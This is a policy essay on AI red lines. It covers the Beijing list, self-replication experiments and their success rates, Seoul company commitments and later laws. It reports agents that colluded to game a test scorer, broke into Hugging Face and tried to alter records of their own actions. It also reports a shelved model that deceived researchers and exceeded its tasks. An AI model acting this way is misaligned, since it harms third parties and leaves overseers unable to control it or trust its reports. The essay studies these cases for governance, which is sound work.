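Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the statement and then criticised it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, call the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why these dangers are on the list and others are not. They start from a model of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some event triggers a failure, the AI system begins to harm people, and the harm escalates until it threatens humanity's existence. Red lines should therefore remove likely triggers, help people react quickly to a failure, and slow the escalation. From this they derive four:

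- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone take action against large numbers of people without their consent, for example through mass surveillance or manipulation.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently carry out research that poses substantial risks to humanity or has no clear benefit for it.

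This scheme covers all five Beijing lines. It puts deception and power seeking under oversight, cyberattacks under infrastructure, and replication and weapons under research. Its line on mass action is not in the Beijing statement.

The scheme does show what the Beijing list lacks, but the two sets of lines don't match closely. The Beijing line on weapons covers AI that assists people, while the scheme's fourth line restricts research that AI does independently. A chatbot that helps a terrorist would at best fall under the scheme's line on mass action. The scheme's lines would also be harder to test than most of the Beijing ones, because an inspector would have to decide what benefits humanity. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge some of this and list terms, such as "critical decisions", that still need a working definition.

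The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025, is more concerned with enforcement. Its contributors, who include Stuart Russell, want a red line to meet three criteria:

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and clearly breaks society's norms.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way in all contexts, places and times.

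They add that compliance should be difficult enough to force improvements in safety engineering, so a red line that a developer can satisfy with a simple output filter achieves little. They apply the criteria to nine candidates, without endorsing any as regulation. Bans on defamation and discrimination do badly on universality because the law differs between countries. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction does badly on clarity, for much the same reason that the Beijing weapons line is hard to test. They raise no such objection to bans on self-replication and breaking into computer systems, which are also among the nine. The list does not include power seeking.

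Power seeking would not easily meet the first criterion. Suppose an agent has to finish a large calculation by the evening and rents a second server to do it. It now controls more resources, and whether it has gained them "unduly" depends on what its user would have accepted. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests replacing the phrase with something like an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This is more precise, but it also covers renting the server, and perhaps installing a useful program. The article's other suggestion, a list of special cases, looks more promising. Self-replication is much easier to define because testers can check whether a second copy of the system is running.

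### Whether AI has crossed the replication line

The signatories wanted tests for the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. Nine months later, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed one, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024). They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

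Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model refused. Among the failures, one system shut down the server that ran its own model because of a suspected technical conflict, and Llama sometimes started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model.

OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported that these could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues used much the same method but ran the model inside a slightly better program, which made it plan several steps ahead. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), adds that earlier evaluations had tested the necessary skills separately, whereas the Fudan team tested the whole task. Whichever difference explains the results, they show that a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

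The experiment's setup also made copying easy. The model's files were in the folder where the system started, the computer could run two copies at once, and there was no security to overcome. The researchers left the harder case, in which an AI system must first obtain its own hardware, to future work. A system could also escape a shutdown by copying itself, but only after the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and ordered the system to replicate. The study shows that these systems could copy themselves when told to, but it gives no evidence that they were inclined to.

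Later evaluations extended the result to more models and harder conditions. *SOCK* (2025), a self-replication benchmark, tested eight models and recorded success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, objected that earlier experiments had given the system access to the machine it was meant to copy itself to. In their own experiments, the system had to break into that machine first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, though it refused more than half the time. A small Qwen model that runs on a single data-centre chip also reached 33%. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India,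 in under three hours with no human involvement after the first instruction.

The 81% figure needs a qualification because Claude and GPT have no access to their own model files, so the researchers had them install a copy of a Qwen model instead. The Beijing line covers copies of the system itself and new systems of at least similar ability, but that Qwen model did far worse than Claude on the same task. So, strictly speaking, Claude did not cross the line in this experiment, although the Qwen models that copied themselves did.

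Air and colleagues also note that they built the target machines themselves, with one easy weakness each and no defences, and told the system which machine to attack. They think finding a badly protected server with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle for a system on the real internet.

The evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is mixed. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster.

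Whether this is a violation depends partly on the version of the red line. The Beijing version requires "explicit human approval and assistance". On the most natural reading, a system that can copy itself without help crosses the line even if someone told it to. The Global Call's version requires only explicit human authorisation, so a developer could argue that the Fudan replication was authorised because the researchers ordered it. The supporting article on the OECD's blog also omits "be able to" and describes the line as a system "copying or improving itself without human approval", which changes a ban on a capability into a ban on an act.

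The looser versions have some merit, because an engineer may reasonably ask an agent to set up a second server with the same model, and under the Beijing version no system should be able to do that alone. But the looser versions are harder to test, and they make it more important to settle whose approval counts, since a criminal who orders a model to spread across the internet has also approved it.

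If governments adopted the Beijing version today, they would ban models that people have already downloaded and nobody can recall. A narrower line, against systems that can copy themselves onto machines without the owner's permission, would be closer to the actual danger. The 2026 results suggest that some models can already cross that line too, at least when the target machine is poorly defended.

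### The cyberattack line and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat in the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

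This was clearly a cyberattack, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes it as driven "end to end" by an autonomous system. But the Beijing line also requires that the attack result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

So far there is little public evidence of that. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists later findings, including access to five customer datasets, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face had still found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* rules out any effect on OpenAI's customer data.

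The lawsuits do not give a figure for the damage either. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It sought no money damages and claimed dozens of hours of staff time as its own injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by then.

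California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of gains and fines of $2,500 per violation, none of which is compensation for a loss. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses at other organisations. Someone could call this "equivalent harm", a term the Beijing statement does not define.

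The line is about what a system is able to do, and on that reading the agents crossed it, although the harm on the public record probably falls short of the condition. They compromised part of a company's production infrastructure, and with that kind of access they could probably have caused serious losses if they had been trying to. OpenAI's defence that the test conditions differed from those of its products would not help it, because the statement covers systems in development.

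The World Economic Forum's proposed red line forbids AI systems to break into computers without authorisation, whether or not the break-in causes harm. The incident clearly violated it, and an investigator could have established that within days, without waiting for an estimate of losses.

The incident is also relevant to the red line on deception. Some agents tried to alter records of their own actions, and others worked on manipulating the scorer, which OpenAI relied on to measure their hacking ability. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the transcripts under review. This falls some way short of "consistently" misleading their designers, but a developer that relied only on the scores could have misjudged its system's capabilities.

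### The later dialogues

The signatories said in Beijing that they would build on their list at future dialogues. Judging by the summaries of the three held since, they have not added a red line. In Venice in September 2024, they turned to emergency preparations, including international agreement on red lines and on what to do when a system crosses one, as Futurism reported. In Shanghai in July 2025, they declared that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They also asked for global, verifiable red lines with an international body to support them, two months before a similar demand appeared in the Global Call.

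The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on two dangers from the original list, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration's warning that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking capabilities of a state. The declaration calls on states to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on leading models, and it mentions loss of control as a challenge still ahead. The agents broke into Hugging Face less than three months after the meeting.

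## The Seoul commitments on intolerable risk

Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, South Korea and Britain hosted a summit in Seoul. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, 21 May 2024, agreeing to set limits for themselves. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared limits. The Global Call's organisers cite only the company commitments, which have had more effect than the ministers' statement but leave each company to decide which risks it will not tolerate.

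### What the companies promised

The original signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, which makes 20. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company undertakes to:

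1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models are to them;
3. explain how it chose the thresholds, with examples of intolerable situations;
4. describe how it will keep risks within the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one;
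5. "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

By the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the companies had to publish a safety framework showing how they do this.

Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines" in the UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They are red lines only in a loose sense, because a company whose model reaches a Seoul threshold may continue developing or deploying it if it adds good enough safeguards. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon, its developer may still release it behind a filter that blocks such requests, provided the developer judges the remaining risk low enough. Only the promise not to develop or deploy a model resembles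 a prohibition, and it applies only if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough.

Each company also judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need anyone's approval for its decision. It must explain how outsiders are involved in checking its compliance, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so. The text does not provide for an inspector or penalties.

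Another clause lets the companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy, which is in paragraph IV. Read literally, the clause lets a company withdraw even that promise by publishing an explanation, although it would still have to manage its risks effectively in some other way.

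### Which companies published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
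| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a newer but narrower count in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index covers seven of the signatories and finds that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no public framework. Z.ai also signed the Global Call, so signing such texts is poor evidence that a company will follow through. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

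### How independent graders rated the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, compared the 12 frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

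Scores were especially low on the central task from Seoul, defining how much risk a company would accept. No company reached 25%, because the thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Companies use phrases like "may consider" to describe important decisions such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes those decisions. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow.

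These percentages rate only the companies' written frameworks. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or may ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since the industries they compare it with have decades of practice.

The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to give AI companies letter grades. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Z.ai had no framework but received a D-, largely because the reviewers gave it credit for Chinese regulation. The panel included Stuart Russell, whose research centre helped organise the Global Call, and Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement. Both have publicly supported stricter limits, but SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, and its scores do not suggest that the panel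 was too harsh.

### One threshold in three frameworks

When the companies signed in Seoul, Zeng said their thresholds needed to be "interoperable". The thresholds still differ widely, as those for help with biological and chemical weapons show. The table follows the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 comparison, but the consequences listed for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

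| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | Help with known kinds of weapon | "High": the model increases existing dangers | "Tracked": risk of significant but not severe harm |
| Higher level | Help with novel weapons | "Critical": the model creates a new kind of danger | "Critical": risk of severe harm |
| Harm in question | In its legal compliance document, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage; in its voluntary policy, harm on the scale of an existential threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figures |
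| Consequence | The company must make a safety argument for each level | High: no deployment until safeguards are sufficient; Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, at the critical level |

The model that can help a novice make a known chemical weapon would probably reach Anthropic's lower level and OpenAI's High level. At Google DeepMind it could reach either level, depending on whether the company considers the possible harm severe. All three companies define their levels mainly in words. The Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's levels and particular test results, so an outsider who ran the same tests could not tell whether the model had reached High.

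### Weaker promises to halt

At the end of 2025, eight of the 12 frameworks still included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At least one of the strongest promises has since been dropped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which turned key commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own, and they include considering a pause, as the Future of Life Institute points out. By July, the policy had an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", according to the table of contents in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

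In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI's leaders can also reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

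Other parts of the frameworks have become stronger. Anthropic now has rules for regular risk reports and external reviews of them. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models, and Meta has added loss of control. Outsiders can learn more about the risks than in 2024, but the companies have reserved more freedom to proceed despite them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. But according to the Institute, these offers depend on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. No company has offered to stop first, whereas at Seoul each made its promise regardless of what the others did. The conditions on a pause also help the Global Call's case, since only an agreement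 between governments is likely to meet them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the August pause

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model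 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

On the surface, the company did what it promised in Seoul. It tested a model before deployment, found the risk too high and held the model back at some commercial cost.

However, the Seoul promise concerns thresholds that a company has set in advance, and OpenAI's thresholds are levels of dangerous capability, which do not include a tendency to deceive. That tendency matters under the framework only indirectly, because a model that reaches High needs safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. If GPT-6.1 Astra had reached High without adequate safeguards against misalignment, the framework would have required OpenAI to hold it back. OpenAI may have reasoned this way, but in its September explanation it referred to a "bar" and to company standards, not to a threshold.

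OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. A model that exceeds its permissions is a bad product, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The decision is best understood as the company's own, separate from the Seoul commitments but consistent with them. OpenAI continued the series with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

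A less publicised decision in August came closer to the Seoul promise. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test of its hacking ability. The pause affected development as well as release. The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links it to the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. The Global Call's organisers had singled out this threshold as a red line already in operation, because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

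But OpenAI paused only one training run, which is less than halting development, and it began to rewrite the framework during the pause. It may be reasonable to revise rules that a real case has shown to be outdated, and the Seoul text allows it. Still, a threshold that a company can change just as its models reach it does not bind the company as a law would.

### What became of the governments' promise

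The ministers' statement was more cautious than the UK government's publicity for it. The government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers say they "plan to collaborate" with companies and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but they do not promise to adopt any.

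They did agree on which dangers the thresholds should cover. One is substantial help for non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by deception or by replicating without "explicit human approval or permission". Both overlap with the list scientists had drawn up in Beijing. The United States signed the statement, but China took part in the discussions without signing. The statement is arguably a better precedent than the company text for a campaign addressed to governments, so it is odd that the Global Call's list leaves it out.

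The next two summits each produced a declaration, but neither declaration set the thresholds. In Paris in February 2025, dozens of countries signed a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Delhi summit in February 2026 was mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean setting limits only after the systems they are meant to govern have been built.

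### Which parts became law

Lawmakers have built more on the company text than the summits did on the ministers' statement. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright and also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, justify them and leave a safety margin. In a version of the promise to halt, they may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

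Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, have similar provisions. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The damage threshold in OpenAI's voluntary framework is higher, starting at hundreds of billions of dollars.

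California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. The Seoul commitments include no such requirement, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give voluntary promises some force but may discourage companies from making them. A company risks a fine if it promises to stop at a precise test score and then continues, but it faces little risk if it only promises to "consider" stopping.

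Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so which one contains a promise to halt could matter a great deal in court.

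### Whether companies should set the thresholds

At the launch of the Global Call, its organisers objected that nothing prevented Meta, xAI or any other company from setting thresholds too high, or from setting none. Without common rules, they argued, careful companies would be at a disadvantage and standards would fall. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic support this argument, since both now make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. The objection about companies that set no threshold is now weaker, at least for large developers that operate in California or the EU. But no regulator has yet fixed the capability level at which a company must stop, so a company can still set its threshold too high.

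The case for letting companies set thresholds is that nobody knows yet where they should be. Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar then at the University of Toronto, praised the Seoul commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju made a similar point. A treaty threshold would be hard to correct if models already in use turned out to cross it, as happened with the Beijing line on self-replication. Developers also know their models best and can revise a test within weeks.

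Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that this argument holds only in part. A company that copied the best practice of all its peers would score only 28% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, and that fits the view that the science is immature. The same company would score 75% on governance, but the median score is 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer. Other industries worked out how to do these things long ago, so immature measurement doesn't justify failing to do them.

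Governments could also set only part of a threshold. California already defines the scale of harm and lets developers choose the tests. A stricter version would have an independent body check the results and decide whether the developer may proceed. When Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in 2024, he said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".
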